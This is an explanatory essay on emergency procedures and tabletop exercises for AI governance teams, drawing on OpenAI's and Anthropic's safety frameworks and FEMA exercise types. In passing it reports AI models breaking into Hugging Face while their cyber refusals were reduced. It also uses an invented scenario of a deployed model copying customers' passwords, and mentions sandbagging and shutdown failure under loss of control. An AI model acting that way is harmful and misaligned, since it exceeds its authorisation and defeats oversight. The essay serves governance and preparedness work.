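# Emergency simulations and tabletop exercises for AI governance teams

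## What an emergency exercise is, and what it is meant to prevent

An emergency exercise is a rehearsal in which the people who would handle an emergency work through an invented one, by talking it over or acting it out, and then fix whatever went wrong. Public emergency services have long run such exercises for floods, fires and dam failures. At a company that builds advanced AI, the emergency might be a stolen model, or a model that breaks into outside computers. The participants are the people who decide whether to release, restrict or withdraw a model.

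In an invented case, an engineer at an AI company gets an alert at 9.40 on a Friday evening about a model that customers use to manage their cloud accounts. The model appears to be copying passwords to an outside address. She can cut its access to tools, which would stop the copying but also stop work for several thousand paying customers. Under the company's rules, only the chief executive or someone he has named may withdraw a released model. The chief executive is on a ten-hour flight, and the person he named left the company in June. On a hastily arranged call, a safety adviser wants the model turned off, but a sales manager points out that one of the customers is a hospital. The model keeps running because nobody on the call knows whether they are allowed to decide.

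### Who decides on an ordinary day

An AI governance team usually spans several departments. It consists of everyone whose advice or consent a company needs before it releases or restricts a model: safety advisers, security staff, lawyers, senior executives and the board. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published descriptions of how they divide this work.

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group advises on releases that could pose a severe risk. The company's leaders appoint its members for one-year terms. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the group reviews test results and planned safeguards for each such release and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security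 practices* named Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, as the committee's chair. In the same update, the company promised to brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. The chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer and the general counsel can all propose changes to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026. Under that framework, response teams investigate safety incidents and contain them if necessary.

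Anthropic gives a larger role to a single post, the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, this officer and the chief executive together judge whether a risk assessment is adequate and decide what follows from it for development and release. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects part of the board. The board and the trust must both approve the decision if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' systems pose much of the risk anyway.

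These arrangements suit decisions that take weeks. Anthropic, for example, asks outside reviewers of its risk reports to comment within 30 days. OpenAI's 2025 framework covers urgent cases in a two-sentence "fast-track" paragraph. Under it, the advisory group can process a report urgently, and its chair should coordinate with the company's leaders on any immediate reaction. The paragraph includes no time limit and no stand-in for a leader who cannot be reached. OpenAI may well deal with both in its separate incident response plan, which it summarises in the 2026 framework.

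Job assignments and rules also change, sometimes quickly. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI is revising its rules after an incident in which its models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The same month, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to the machine-written summary in OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). An engineer using an emergency call list that still included the old team would call people who now have other jobs.

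### Overrides, departures and bypasses

An emergency procedure is a written rule that defines what counts as an emergency, who may declare one, what they may then do, and when those powers end. Declaring an emergency is called invocation, and it grants special powers. The most important is the power to override an ordinary rule, which means suspending it because of the emergency.

A stopping override halts work or access, such as by cutting the Friday model off from its tools. Axios reported a much larger stop in August 2026, when OpenAI paused two weeks of reinforcement-learning training (the stage at which a model learns from rewards) and kept its largest planned run on hold. A stopping override can come too late, as when the people on the Friday call spend three hours trying to reach someone on a plane, and by then the passwords are gone. It can also fail because the person who gave the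 order lacked the authority. Suppose the engineer cuts access at 9.50 on her own judgement. At 10.20 a support manager, who sees an outage and no order from anyone he recognises, turns the access back on. A company's general freedom to stop does not solve this, because it does not establish which employee may order a stop at ten at night. Anthropic (2026), for example, made explicit in April only that the company may pause development whenever it thinks fit, even where its policy does not require a pause.

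A waiving override sets aside a safeguard or review so that work can continue. Suppose that by midnight on Friday the engineers have a repaired model, but the rules require a two-day safety review before it can replace the faulty one, and an executive waives the review. If the repair has also disabled a filter against requests for malicious software, the company has skipped the check that would have caught the mistake. The Hugging Face incident gives some idea of the stakes, although it involved no emergency waiver. OpenAI found that the models responsible had been running with reduced cyber refusals so that testers could measure their abilities. This made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks.

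The two risks call for different precautions. A company that worries only about stopping too slowly may write a rule that lets any senior person do anything in an emergency, and an executive can then use it to skip a review.

Both kinds of override can be proper. The trouble starts when an override is improvised, meaning that people make it up at the time, with no authority, limits or form set beforehand. The people on the Friday call agree that the most senior of them will decide, and he orders the model turned off. Nobody settles how long the order lasts or who has to agree before the model comes back. He may have been right to stop it, but the next group in the same position will invent some other arrangement, and may use it to keep a model running.

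In a recorded departure, someone steps outside the procedure and declares, explains and logs the step at the time, so that others can review it. Suppose the procedure requires two signatures to cut a model's access, and the head of security cannot find anyone else to sign. She cuts access alone, writes in the incident log at 10.05 that she acted without the second signature and why, and asks for a review on Monday.

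A bypass means skipping a required safeguard, reviewer or decision-maker without authority and without a record. For example, a release manager bypasses the safety advisers if he puts the repaired model live without mentioning that they have not seen it.

Whether an act is a bypass depends on the rules in force. OpenAI's leaders reserved the right in the 2025 framework to decide without the Safety Advisory Group's participation, so an OpenAI chief executive who released an urgent fix without waiting for the group would be using a power that comes with the job. An Anthropic executive who quietly went ahead without the board in the situation that requires its approval would be committing a bypass. The categories can overlap, because an improvised waiver of a required review is also a bypass if nobody writes it down.

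A departure from a rule counts as recorded only if someone declares it at the time, so some lapses are hard to classify. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of model evaluations three days after its own three-month interval ended, a lapse it identified when reviewing its first year under the policy. It is unclear from the published account whether anyone declared the delay on the day. Anthropic now also commits to discussing noteworthy deviations from its safety practices, including temporary ones, in its risk reports. These reports are useful to outsiders, but they come too late for colleagues who need to know at the time which rule no longer applies.

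An emergency exercise is meant to reduce bypasses and improvised overrides. It isn't meant to reduce overrides overall, and a team that rehearses well might stop its models more often than before.

### The seven types of exercise

Emergency planners in the United States share a vocabulary for exercises, which the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) maintains. FEMA's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020) sorts exercises into seven types. Seminars, workshops, tabletops and games are discussion-based. Drills, functional exercises and full-scale exercises are operations-based, meaning that people respond in real time, for instance by making calls or moving staff. The AI examples below apply these categories, which FEMA wrote for public authorities and the organisations that work with them.

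| Type | What people do | What it can test at an AI company | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seminar | Listen to presentations on plans and authorities | Little; it tells staff who may withdraw a model | Whether they could use what they heard |
| Workshop | Write something together, such as a procedure | Whether security, legal and safety staff can agree on a text | Whether the text holds up in a particular case |
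| Tabletop | Discuss an invented emergency with a facilitator | Whether the procedure covers the problem, and whether players agree on who decides | Whether the switch works, and whether people would obey the procedure |
| Game | Make moves under set rules, often in teams, and face the consequences | How one choice affects the next, as when an attacker reacts to a shutdown | Whether the real systems and staff could carry out the moves |
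| Drill | Carry out a single function | Whether the engineer on duty can cut a model's tool access, and how long it takes | Whether anyone would have given the order |
| Functional | Run the response in real time, usually with simulated movement of staff and equipment | Whether managers follow the procedure against the clock | Whether the actions they only simulated would have worked |
| Full-scale | Respond in real time with real staff and equipment, often across several organisations | Whether the company, its cloud provider and a government agency can act together | How people behave when the harm is real |

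A tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion in which the people who would handle an emergency work through an invented one and say what they would decide, without touching any real system. FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions* outlines a simple and an advanced form. In the simple form, the facilitator presents a fixed situation and the group works through a list of problems. In the advanced form, the situation changes as players receive messages that the planners wrote beforehand, and the players' decisions affect what happens next.

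Each such message is an inject, a new piece of information that players get at a set moment. In a tabletop on the Friday case, one inject might be that the deputy's number doesn't work, and a later one that a reporter is calling. The planners also mark the decision points, the moments when the procedure requires a particular person to make a particular choice, because an evaluator can score those. "The head of security decides by 10.00 whether to invoke the procedure" is a decision point, but "the team discusses its options" isn't, because it names no particular person or choice. Afterwards, as they should after a real incident, somebody writes an after-action report, which describes what the exercise showed and assigns each fix a person and a date.

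The limits of a tabletop follow from its form. Grance, Nolan and colleagues (2006), in *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities*, a US government guide that JAMK's *What is a cyber exercise* quotes, defined it as discussion only, with no deployment of equipment. So when the engineer tells the table that she would revoke the model's credentials, the facilitator has to take her word for it. Perhaps her account lacks the permission, or the old credentials go on working for another hour. A drill, a practice run of that one action on the live system or a test copy, would show it. (OpenAI promised "safety drills" in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in 2023 and moved them down its list of priorities in 2025.)

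A tabletop is also a poor test of whether people would do what they say. FEMA advises facilitators to remind players that they are deciding in a "no-fault environment", which helps them speak frankly but removes most of what makes the real decision hard. An executive can say he would take the product down without having to deal with an angry customer. *EP 1110-2-13*, the US Army Corps of Engineers' dam-safety guidance, describes tabletops as low in stress, with little attention to real time and plenty of chances to stop and talk. A functional exercise is closer to a real emergency, since players work under stress and against the clock while, in FEMA's version, evaluators compare their actions with what the plan requires. It also takes more work, and the Corps schedules one every four years, compared with a tabletop every year.

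### Two claims about rehearsal

The case for rehearsing emergencies rests on the claims that rehearsal exposes faults in a procedure and that it makes people more likely to follow the procedure under pressure. Either could be true without the other. A team might find and fix twenty faults during an exercise and still improvise in a real emergency. Or it might learn a bad procedure by heart and call someone who left in June. Following a procedure helps only if the procedure is sound, and even a sound one will sometimes fit the emergency so badly that improvising is right.

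The claim that exercises find faults is fairly easy to support, because exercises produce the evidence. If a tabletop turns up a dead phone number or two executives who each believe the decision is theirs, the after-action report is enough to show that the fault existed. The remaining questions are whether a careful reader with a staff list would have found the same fault in an afternoon, and whether anyone then fixed it. FEMA lists only outcomes of this kind for a tabletop, namely recommended revisions to plans, policies and procedures, and a report.

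To show that rehearsal changes conduct, researchers have to observe people in a real emergency, or in a realistic and stressful imitation of one, and compare those who had rehearsed with similar people who had not. Players who feel better prepared after an exercise haven't yet shown how they act under pressure. Calmer emergencies at companies that rehearse aren't enough evidence either, because those companies are probably careful in other ways too. Counting departures from procedure can also mislead. A bypass by definition leaves no record, and a team that has learned to log its departures will have more of them on file than a team that hides them, so the better-rehearsed team can look less disciplined.

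## What AI developers and governments have promised and rehearsed

OpenAI and Anthropic each publicly promised to rehearse emergencies, and each later removed the promise from its policy. They may still rehearse; an OpenAI spokesperson told Axios in October 2026 that the company conducts preparedness exercises. But outsiders cannot hold a company to a commitment if it no longer states how often it will rehearse or for which emergencies. Government agencies and research institutes have also run AI exercises, though these reveal little about whether a particular company would follow its own rules.

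### OpenAI's yearly drills

In the first version of its *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, OpenAI listed safety drills among its accountability measures, along with outside audits and access for external researchers. The Safety Advisory Group would call for drills, at a recommended minimum of once a year, and the Preparedness team would manage them.

OpenAI used the word "drill" more broadly than FEMA, whose drills cover a single function. It wanted the organisation to build "muscle memory" by working out and practising its responses to some foreseeable emergencies. That is closer to a tabletop exercise with elements of a workshop.

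The company also wanted to know how its default response would stand up to "the pressures of our business or our culture". Testing this is probably the most valuable part of the promise, and the hardest to carry out. On the invented Friday call, the argument over the hospital starts because a sales manager is taking part. Safety staff doing a tabletop on the same case by themselves might agree within minutes to turn the model off and conclude that the procedure works. To test business pressure, the planners would have to invite the sales manager and give the chief executive something to lose, such as a launch due the following week.

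Under OpenAI's 2023 rules, the people whose decisions a drill would test also had a say in whether it took place. Drills went through the company's usual decision process, so the chief executive could turn one down unless the board stepped in. The board could see any audit trail from a drill, and staff could see a redacted version, but OpenAI didn't promise to publish the results.

OpenAI's public summary sounded firmer than the framework. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, quotes the summary as promising that the Preparedness team "will conduct regular safety drills", with no mention of a recommendation. He was more interested in who could stop the company, and wanted four groups within it to have a "big red button" that would halt work at once in an emergency. He compared OpenAI's arrangement to the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, when engineers could advise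 but not veto. A button would settle whether the engineer on the Friday call has the authority to stop the model, but not whether she would use it if a sales manager objected. A company can at least begin to explore that in an exercise.

One example at the end of the 2023 framework resembles a tabletop exercise in which nothing goes wrong. The Preparedness team discovers a better way of prompting models, calculates that a model in training will reach a "critical" level of cybersecurity risk within six months, and asks for an urgent review. The advisory group accepts the evidence, the chief executive agrees, and the board doesn't overrule him. The company holds back further development until it has the right safeguards, and an outside auditor confirms that they are sufficient.

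Everyone in this example is available and agrees, and they have six months. A planner could turn it into a useful exercise by changing one fact. For example, the chief executive might think the forecast is wrong, or the prompting method might already be circulating online and work on a model that customers already use. The players would then have to find out whether the procedure still gives them an answer.

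### The switch to red-teaming

The second version of the framework, from April 2025, doesn't repeat the promise. OpenAI listed "Deprioritize safety drills" among the changes and said it was turning to a "more durable approach" of continuous red-teaming and assessment of its safeguards. In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and try to defeat a system's defences. The advisory group's new list of duties doesn't include calling for drills.

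There is a reasonable case for this change. OpenAI was releasing models more often and said it needed testing methods that could keep up. A drill in January may have little to do with the model customers are using in June, whereas a red team can attack every new model. Better safeguards should also mean fewer emergencies. And a good red team looks for weaknesses nobody had considered, rather than the one or two situations that somebody thought of in advance for a yearly drill.

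But the example tests that OpenAI gave in an appendix mostly concern the model and the systems around it. The table lists four of them, each with a decision that the test would not settle. A jailbreak (third row) is a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards.

| Test | What it measures | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red-teaming of monitoring and review systems | How much harmful activity they catch, and how often they raise false alarms | Whether anyone would withdraw the model if the alarms kept coming |
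| Response times of human monitoring teams | How quickly staff detect misuse and act on it | What they would do if blocking accounts wasn't enough |
| Time taken to fix a known jailbreak | How quickly engineers close the gap | Whether the model stays available while they work |
| Studies of people who receive alerts about an AI agent | Whether they understand the alert and act before serious harm occurs | Whether their managers would back them |

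Some of these OpenAI tests still involve people. Response times depend on the staff who review suspicious accounts, and the study of alerts tests human judgement. But they test only the people who handle a problem first, and none requires the chief executive, the advisory group or the board to do anything.

In another passage of the 2025 framework, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. It set conditions, including that the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, that OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly, and that its safeguards must remain stronger than the competitor's. Business pressure would be greatest in the week after such a release. Red-teaming the model would not show whether the company's leaders would respect the conditions under that pressure. In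 a tabletop exercise, the leaders would at least have to say what evidence about the competitor they would accept, and they might discover that they disagree.

OpenAI also argued in the same document that safeguarding stronger models would demand "a new level of planning and coordination across the company". Exercises let people practise that coordination. A company also can't assume that its safeguards will always be switched on. In the Hugging Face incident, the models were running with reduced refusals, so evidence that a model normally refuses hacking tasks would have been of limited use.

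OpenAI could combine the two methods instead of choosing between them. In its security plans of October 2024, Anthropic said that it would work with outside testers to simulate sophisticated attacks, including by insiders and through compromised software suppliers. Suppose that the testers pretend to steal a model and the security staff notice, without knowing it is a test. The exercise has then tested detection, and the organisers can also test decision-making by letting it run until somebody has to decide whether to shut down the model.

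### OpenAI's incident plan

By May 2026 OpenAI had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which it summarised in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI says the plan sets out how staff should decide whether an event is a safety incident, how serious it is, and which teams to notify. The first report might come from automated monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press. After an investigation, the company "may also conduct a retrospective if needed" to record lessons and deal with unfinished tasks.

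The summary doesn't mention exercising the plan, though it does mention regular staff training, tests of security controls with red teams and simulated break-ins, and a review of the framework at least once every 12 months. A reviewer may notice that the framework is out of date with the law but is less likely to notice that two executives each think the same decision is theirs. The full response plan may well include a timetable for exercises, since companies tend to leave operational detail out of public summaries.

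Loss of control, one of the risks in the framework, is hard to prepare for with a written plan alone. OpenAI defines it as the inability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", so a response plan that starts with shutting down the model may fail at that step. Engineers would need a drill, in FEMA's narrow sense, to learn how long a shutdown takes and whether any copies of the model keep running.

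The spokesperson's statement to Axios in October 2026 is therefore welcome, since it indicates that OpenAI does hold exercises of some kind. It is weaker than the 2023 commitment because it sets no minimum for next year, and "preparedness exercises" could mean anything from a one-hour discussion among security engineers to a full day with the chief executive and the board. It would also help to know who runs the exercises, because the Preparedness team, which was to manage the original drills, no longer exists.

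### Anthropic's three scenarios

From October 2024 to February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* included a short commitment on readiness. In the version of May 2025, Anthropic promised to develop internal safety procedures for incidents and to "run exercises to ensure our readiness" for them. It named three scenarios:

- The company has to pause training because a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards.
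- A security incident involves model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need in order to run it.
- Someone finds a severe jailbreak or vulnerability in a released model, and the company may have to restrict access.

This was more specific than OpenAI's promise in one way and less in another. Anthropic's staff knew which emergencies to prepare for, while OpenAI had referred only to "foreseeable scenarios". But Anthropic set no minimum frequency, and didn't say who would take part or who would see the results. (Its basic security standard also called for "compliance drills", which it didn't describe.)

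The three scenarios mainly call for overrides that stop something, such as pausing training, locking down weights or cutting off users. A team that rehearsed them would get less practice in resisting pressure to skip a safeguard. The same policy contained a decision that could have served as a fourth scenario. If Anthropic couldn't put a required safeguard in place immediately, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve an interim one that was faster or simpler, provided it gave the same level of assurance. With customers waiting, it would be tempting to decide that a quick substitute was good enough, so players in a tabletop could practise asking for evidence that it gave the same assurance.

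Anthropic dropped the commitment to exercises when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The governance section of version 3.0 contains seven commitments, on matters such as internal transparency and the protection of employees who report violations, but none concerns incident procedures or exercises. The change log describes the update only as a comprehensive rewrite and links to a separate explanation. By version 3.4, in July, Anthropic had added an eighth commitment, to brief the Long-Term Benefit Trust regularly, but had not restored the one on exercises.

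Anthropic's changed position on pausing may explain part of this. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. The 2026 version commits it to delays only in particular circumstances, such as when it has a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic therefore has less reason to rehearse a compulsory pause. That reasoning doesn't apply to the other two scenarios, because weights can still be stolen and users can still find jailbreaks whatever the company's position on pausing.

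The removal also makes outside checks harder. Both the old policy and the new one provide for a third party to review, about once a year, whether Anthropic has kept its main procedural commitments. Under the old policy, the reviewer could have asked for the dates of the exercises and the after-action reports, but the text of the new one doesn't cover such a request. Anthropic could still volunteer the information in the risk reports it publishes every three to six months. It has promised that these will be candid about its "state of preparedness", but its list of required contents doesn't include exercises.

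None of this shows whether Anthropic held exercises under the old wording or stopped holding them in February 2026. The scaling policy is also no longer the only place to look for its commitments on incidents. Anthropic says in version 3.4 that it will address legal requirements in separate documents where they exceed or differ from the policy.

### What the law adds

The most important of these separate documents is the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic published to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53). The act took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires large AI developers to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major AI company to release its plan, which covers how it would respond to a safety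 incident.

Developers can be required to explain how they would respond without being required to practise the response. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it summarised the main duties as publishing reports on catastrophic risk before releasing powerful new models, reporting critical safety incidents to the state, and protecting whistleblowers. It did not list exercises among them. Anthropic added that the requirements would formalise what it and many other developers already did.

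The law could still affect exercises indirectly. According to Anthropic, developers face fines if they break the commitments in their own frameworks. A company that wrote "we will hold a tabletop with the chief executive every year" into its California framework could therefore be fined for breaking a promise it made voluntarily. OpenAI's framework under the act is its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which doesn't promise drills, so OpenAI wouldn't break a commitment in it by failing to hold one. OpenAI did promise drills in 2023, in its separate *Preparedness Framework*, but it dropped that promise before the act took effect.

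This arrangement may discourage companies from making the promises it enforces. A company lawyer reviewing a draft framework has good reason to strike out a commitment to yearly exercises if the law doesn't require them and the company could be fined for missing one. She may still want the company to hold exercises without announcing them. A legal minimum would remove this incentive, because leaving out the commitment would no longer protect the company from a fine. But a company could meet a badly written minimum with an hour of superficial discussion once a year.

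GovAI describes companies' voluntary safety frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. If legislators continue to build on existing practice, they are less likely to consider requiring exercises that the leading companies no longer mention.

### Exercises by governments and research institutes

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran two tabletop exercises on AI security incidents in 2024, with participants from government and industry. It drew on both for a playbook on sharing information about such incidents, which it published in January 2025. The first exercise lasted four hours and had more than 50 participants, so each would have had less than five minutes to speak if the time had been divided equally. A session of that size is a good way for people to find out whom to call at another organisation, but it shows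 little about how a particular executive would decide, because most players spend most of the time listening.

RAND, an American research institute, has run shorter exercises. It held three sessions in Europe about a fictional model called FlowGPT, and between June 2025 and April 2026 it ran seven two-hour games under the title "Day After AGI". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) An advantage of repeated games over a single large session is that if several groups get stuck at the same point, the difficulty probably lies in the situation rather than in the personalities of one group. But a real emergency might keep a team awake for days, and a two-hour game ends before players have to hand over to replacements who don't know what the first team agreed.

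The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank in California, has worked with a loss-of-control scenario. Invented cases are most useful for this kind of emergency because companies have little experience of it, but it also requires planners to guess the most. If they assume that a shutdown command works, the players may spend the session debating whether to give it. If they assume that it fails, the discussion moves to cloud providers and governments, and the company's own decision rights hardly come up.

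None of these exercises measured whether participants followed a procedure more closely in a later emergency than people who hadn't taken part, so they don't show that rehearsal changes conduct. Using a fictional model also limits which problems an exercise can reveal. Players in a session on FlowGPT may discover that nobody knows which authority to call, but not that the deputy named in a real company's emergency procedure has left, because the session doesn't use that procedure.

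## Writing the emergency procedure before testing it

A company needs a written emergency procedure before it can test whether its staff would follow one. Without a procedure, evaluators at an exercise can only watch people improvise. Two evaluators on the Friday call could disagree about whether the most senior person was right to take charge and have no way to settle it. They would also have no decision points to score.

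An unscripted session can still be a good way to start. People who handle alerts know which colleagues answer the phone at night, and a workshop that starts with their habits will probably produce a more usable procedure than a lawyer could write alone. The procedure should be short, because an engineer will be reading it late in the evening while handling an alert.

The table shows one way to fill in the parts. It makes stopping easy and waiving hard. The times are examples that a company would adjust to its own products.

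| Part | To stop something | To waive a safeguard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | A measured threshold or a reasonable suspicion | A danger that the safeguard itself is making worse |
| Who may invoke | The engineer on duty, or anyone on the safety or security rota | The chief executive and the head of safety, or their deputies |
| Signatures | One | Two, from separate reporting lines |
| Scope | Tool access, new sign-ups or a whole model, but not deletion | Waiting times and meetings, but never the log or the review |
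| Log | Within 15 minutes of acting | Before the waiver takes effect |
| Notification | Executives, support staff and affected customers at once | The board the same day |
| Expiry | A decision within 12 hours on whether to continue | 24 hours, after which the safeguard returns |
| Review | Within a week, by someone who did not invoke | Within two working days, by someone who did not invoke |

### What counts as an emergency, and who may declare one

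A company can define an emergency by a measurement or leave it to somebody's judgement. The first version of Anthropic's scaling policy, from September 2023, relied mainly on measurement. Anthropic promised to test models for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure of training effort that also counts better methods), and at least every three months. It aimed to set a warning threshold about sixfold below the level it considered dangerous, so that a model that improved between tests would still trigger the warning in time. If it found that a model in training had already passed the dangerous level, it would immediately lock down the model's weights.

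People can argue about a numerical threshold months in advance, and a sales manager can't talk it down at ten at night. But it covers only dangers that somebody has thought to measure. Models may also perform differently in tests than in real use, a problem called sandbagging that OpenAI lists among the areas it is still researching. On the Friday evening, the engineer has only some odd traffic, which crosses no threshold. People using their judgement can respond better to surprises, but they can also stretch it to justify whatever they already wanted to do. Either a threshold or a judgement should be enough to trigger a stop. A waiver needs a narrower trigger, such as a filter that prevents engineers from using the model to repair a leak, and a missed launch date shouldn't qualify.

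The threshold for triggering the procedure can also be too high. OpenAI's fast-track clause applies when "a risk of severe harm rapidly develops", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Friday model probably wouldn't meet that threshold, given what the engineer knows at 9.40. A high threshold makes sense for calling in a company's most senior safety advisers, but a company also needs a lower one for switching something off, because the early signs of a disaster can look a lot like a minor fault.

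Whoever sees the problem first can act fastest but may know little about the customers. An executive can weigh a hospital's need for the service against the risk of exposing passwords, but may be hard to reach. A company can use both by letting the engineer on duty order a short stop and having an executive decide whether to extend it. Each post on the list needs deputies and a time limit, say ten minutes without an answer, after which authority passes to the next person. Without the limit, people would lose time deciding how long to wait. Listing posts instead of names keeps the procedure accurate when someone resigns, but somebody also has to keep the duty rota up to date so that people know whom to call.

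### Why stopping should be easier than waiving

Suppose the engineer thinks there is a one in five chance that the model is stealing passwords. Cutting off its tools for an hour would cost customers $100,000 in lost work, and an hour of theft would cost them $5 million. Waiting an hour therefore has an expected cost of $1 million, ten times the cost of cutting off the tools. She should cut them off even though the model probably isn't stealing passwords. She can use the hour to investigate, and if she finds no theft, customers will have their service back before midnight.

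Mistakenly waiving a safeguard is often harder to undo than mistakenly stopping a model. If the company puts a badly repaired model live and somebody uses it to write malicious software, withdrawing the model later won't remove the software. Getting a second signature takes perhaps half an hour. The procedure should therefore let one person stop a model but require two to waive a safeguard.

The two signatories should be in separate reporting lines, because a second signature adds little protection if it comes from someone who works for the first signatory. For the same reason, the rule has to apply to the chief executive as well. OpenAI already lists approval by several people among its controls on access to unreleased model weights. Anthropic goes further in its July 2026 recommendations for the industry, saying that developers of AI that could automate research will probably need controls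 that limit the ability of staff, "up to and including the company's CEO", to get around the rules on internal use.

The hospital complicates this argument. If its staff manage their systems through the model, an hour without it might lock doctors out of patient records. If that harm is valued at $2 million, stopping the model costs about twice as much as waiting, which reverses the result of the engineer's calculation. A needless stop could then hurt people who had nothing to do with the problem. Repeated needless stops also do slower harm, because after three false alarms managers will start to discourage the fourth.

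That is a good reason to prepare smaller stops, but not to require more signatures, which would cause a delay for every customer. The engineer could cut the model's access to passwords and leave the rest running, or switch the hospital to an older model. Anthropic's May 2025 policy mentioned similar measures, including blocking some responses and substituting a less capable model in a particular domain. If several measures were safe enough, the company would choose the one that changed least for customers. OpenAI's advisory group likewise aims for recommendations that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". A company can also ask customers beforehand whether they could cope with an outage, and keep a phone number for each one that could not.

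Engineers have to build these smaller stops in advance. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, that it has technical controls for rapid mitigation (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications*, 2025). Such controls are necessary, but a company also has to decide which employee may use them.

Some stops are also permanent. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, the company would lock down the weights of an unexpectedly dangerous model first and then bring in the chief executive and the chief information security officer to consider deleting them. This division is sensible because a lockdown can be undone and a deletion can't. The test should be whether a step is reversible, not whether people call it a stop. Switching off a monitoring system removes a safeguard, and so does turning a stopped model back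 on. The support manager who restores access at 10.20 on Friday should therefore need the same two signatures as anyone else waiving a protection.

### What may be waived

Most of the time a company can save in an emergency is time spent waiting or in meetings. The repaired model on Friday faces a two-day safety review, but perhaps the reviewers need only five hours to do the work and the model sits in a queue for the rest. The procedure can let executives skip the queue while keeping the tests. An executive who also wants to drop a test should have to name a substitute and explain why it would catch the same mistakes.

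The procedure should list requirements that no one can waive, so that people don't have to win an argument about them under pressure. The log and the later review belong on that list, since an executive who could waive them could hide every other waiver. Legal duties and the protection of employees who raise concerns belong there too. A company may also want to add its most important safeguards, such as filters that block help with biological weapons.

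But no one can foresee every emergency, and a flat ban could someday block the only useful response. Suppose a cyberattack is spreading through hospitals, and the filter on hacking requests also stops defenders from using the model to analyse it. A company could let its board, but not the people on duty, lift the ban. The board can meet within hours if it has planned to, and a board member who isn't trying to get the product back online may find it easier to refuse.

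### The log and the reporting deadlines

A log entry needs the name of the person acting, the time, the rule she is setting aside, the reason and when the override ends. She can log a stop afterwards, but she should log a waiver before acting, because writing "we are skipping the malware test because" may change somebody's mind. An entry such as "urgent operational need" is no use to a reviewer, even though a menu of reasons is quicker to fill in and easier to count.

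The log also has to record when the company learned of the incident, because reporting deadlines depend on it. According to Anthropic's summary of California's SB 53, companies have 15 days to report critical safety incidents. The act sets a shorter limit when there is immediate danger to life, and other places have their own limits. The EU deadlines below are for a first report under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act.

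| Rules | Incident | Deadline | Status in October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Safety incident | 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Act duties have applied since August 2025 |
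| EU code | Serious security breach, including theft of weights | 5 days | As above |
| EU code | Death of a person | 10 days | As above |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days | As above |

Weekends count towards reporting deadlines. Under the EU code, a company that learns on a Friday evening that its model has disrupted a power grid has until Sunday evening to report it. Monday would be too late to consult a lawyer, so the rota needs one too. The procedure should also make clear that a report to a regulator can be incomplete. Otherwise staff may delay reporting until they understand what happened.

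A company may have to decide which response plan applies before it can notify anyone. OpenAI keeps one plan for AI safety incidents and another for cybersecurity incidents, and a model that copies passwords could fall under either. Separate plans let specialists work with instructions they know, but each team may assume that the other has told the regulator. An emergency procedure that covers both plans can assign that job to one person.

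Other developers may need a warning as well, particularly if a jailbreak works on several companies' models. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, unauthorised access to models and dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear how the agreement is used. The procedure should specify who may send such a warning, since an engineer might reasonably fear leaking company secrets.

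### Expiry and review

An override without an end date can outlast the emergency by months because the person who invoked it has gone back to her normal job. Automatic expiry prevents this, partly by making renewal a nuisance. Expiry is straightforward for a waiver. The safeguard comes back after 24 hours, and anyone who still wants it waived has to gather both signatures again.

The engineer's authority to keep the model off on her own signature should expire at a deadline, but the model should not come back on by itself. An automatic restart would be dangerous because the Friday model could resume copying passwords at 9.50 on Saturday morning while the engineers were still asleep. By the deadline an executive must either extend the stop or approve a restart, and the model stays off until he decides. If he forgets, the hospital is left without the model, so the procedure needs a deputy for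 that decision too.

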